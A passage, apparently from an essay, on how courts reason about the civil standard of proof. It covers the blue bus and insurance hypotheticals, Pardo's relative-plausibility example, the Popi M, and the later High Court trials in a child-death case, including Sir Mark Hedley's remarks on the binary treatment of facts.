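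A commenter on Spiegelhalter's post had a similar concern about insurance. If insurers are right in most disputed claims, a court that relied on that fact alone could decide for the insurer without looking at the particular claim. Hunt and Mostyn accept that proof requires more than probability. If Mrs. Brown has no other evidence, she can rationally have a credence of 0.6 that a blue bus hit her, but that credence may not justify a verdict.

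The appeal courts may want judges to look for the best explanation of the evidence instead of calculating a probability. Hunt and Mostyn see merit in this but note that "more compelling" is vague. The best available explanation may also be a poor one, like the submarine. They suggest that a judge could choose the best explanation and then check that it is more likely than not, or compare it with all the alternatives combined.

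Some American scholars would drop the second step. Michael Pardo gives an example in which the claimant's story has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has 0.2, and he argues that the claimant should win. The remaining 0.4 belongs to possibilities that neither side has described, and he sees no reason to count all of it for the defendant. This makes sense if the defendant would be liable under many of those possibilities. If possibilities in which the defendant is liable made up half of the remaining 0.4, the total probability of liability would be 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. But the owners of the Popi M had to show that a peril of the sea caused the loss, so an unidentified kind of wear and tear would not have helped them.

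### The later trials

Hunt and Mostyn complained that, after Re A, judges could no longer explain their findings by referring to the laws of probability. The case of the ten-year-old girl returned to court in *A Local Authority v M & F & Ors* (High Court, 2019), where the new judge began with King's criticisms, including the word "pseudo-mathematical". He found the mother responsible for the death, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision too.

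Sir Mark Hedley heard the third trial in the High Court, reported as *London Borough of Southwark v A Family* (2020). He set himself three questions, each about whether something was "more probable than not". Lady Hale had said in Re B that judges can generally decide where the truth lies without relying on the burden of proof, but Hedley remarked that his long experience as a trial judge did not wholly bear this out. He accepted Lord Hoffmann's rule that a court must treat a fact as having a value of 0 or 1, and said that a legal system perhaps inevitably needs such a rule, but he added that "it does not accord exactly with the realities of human life".
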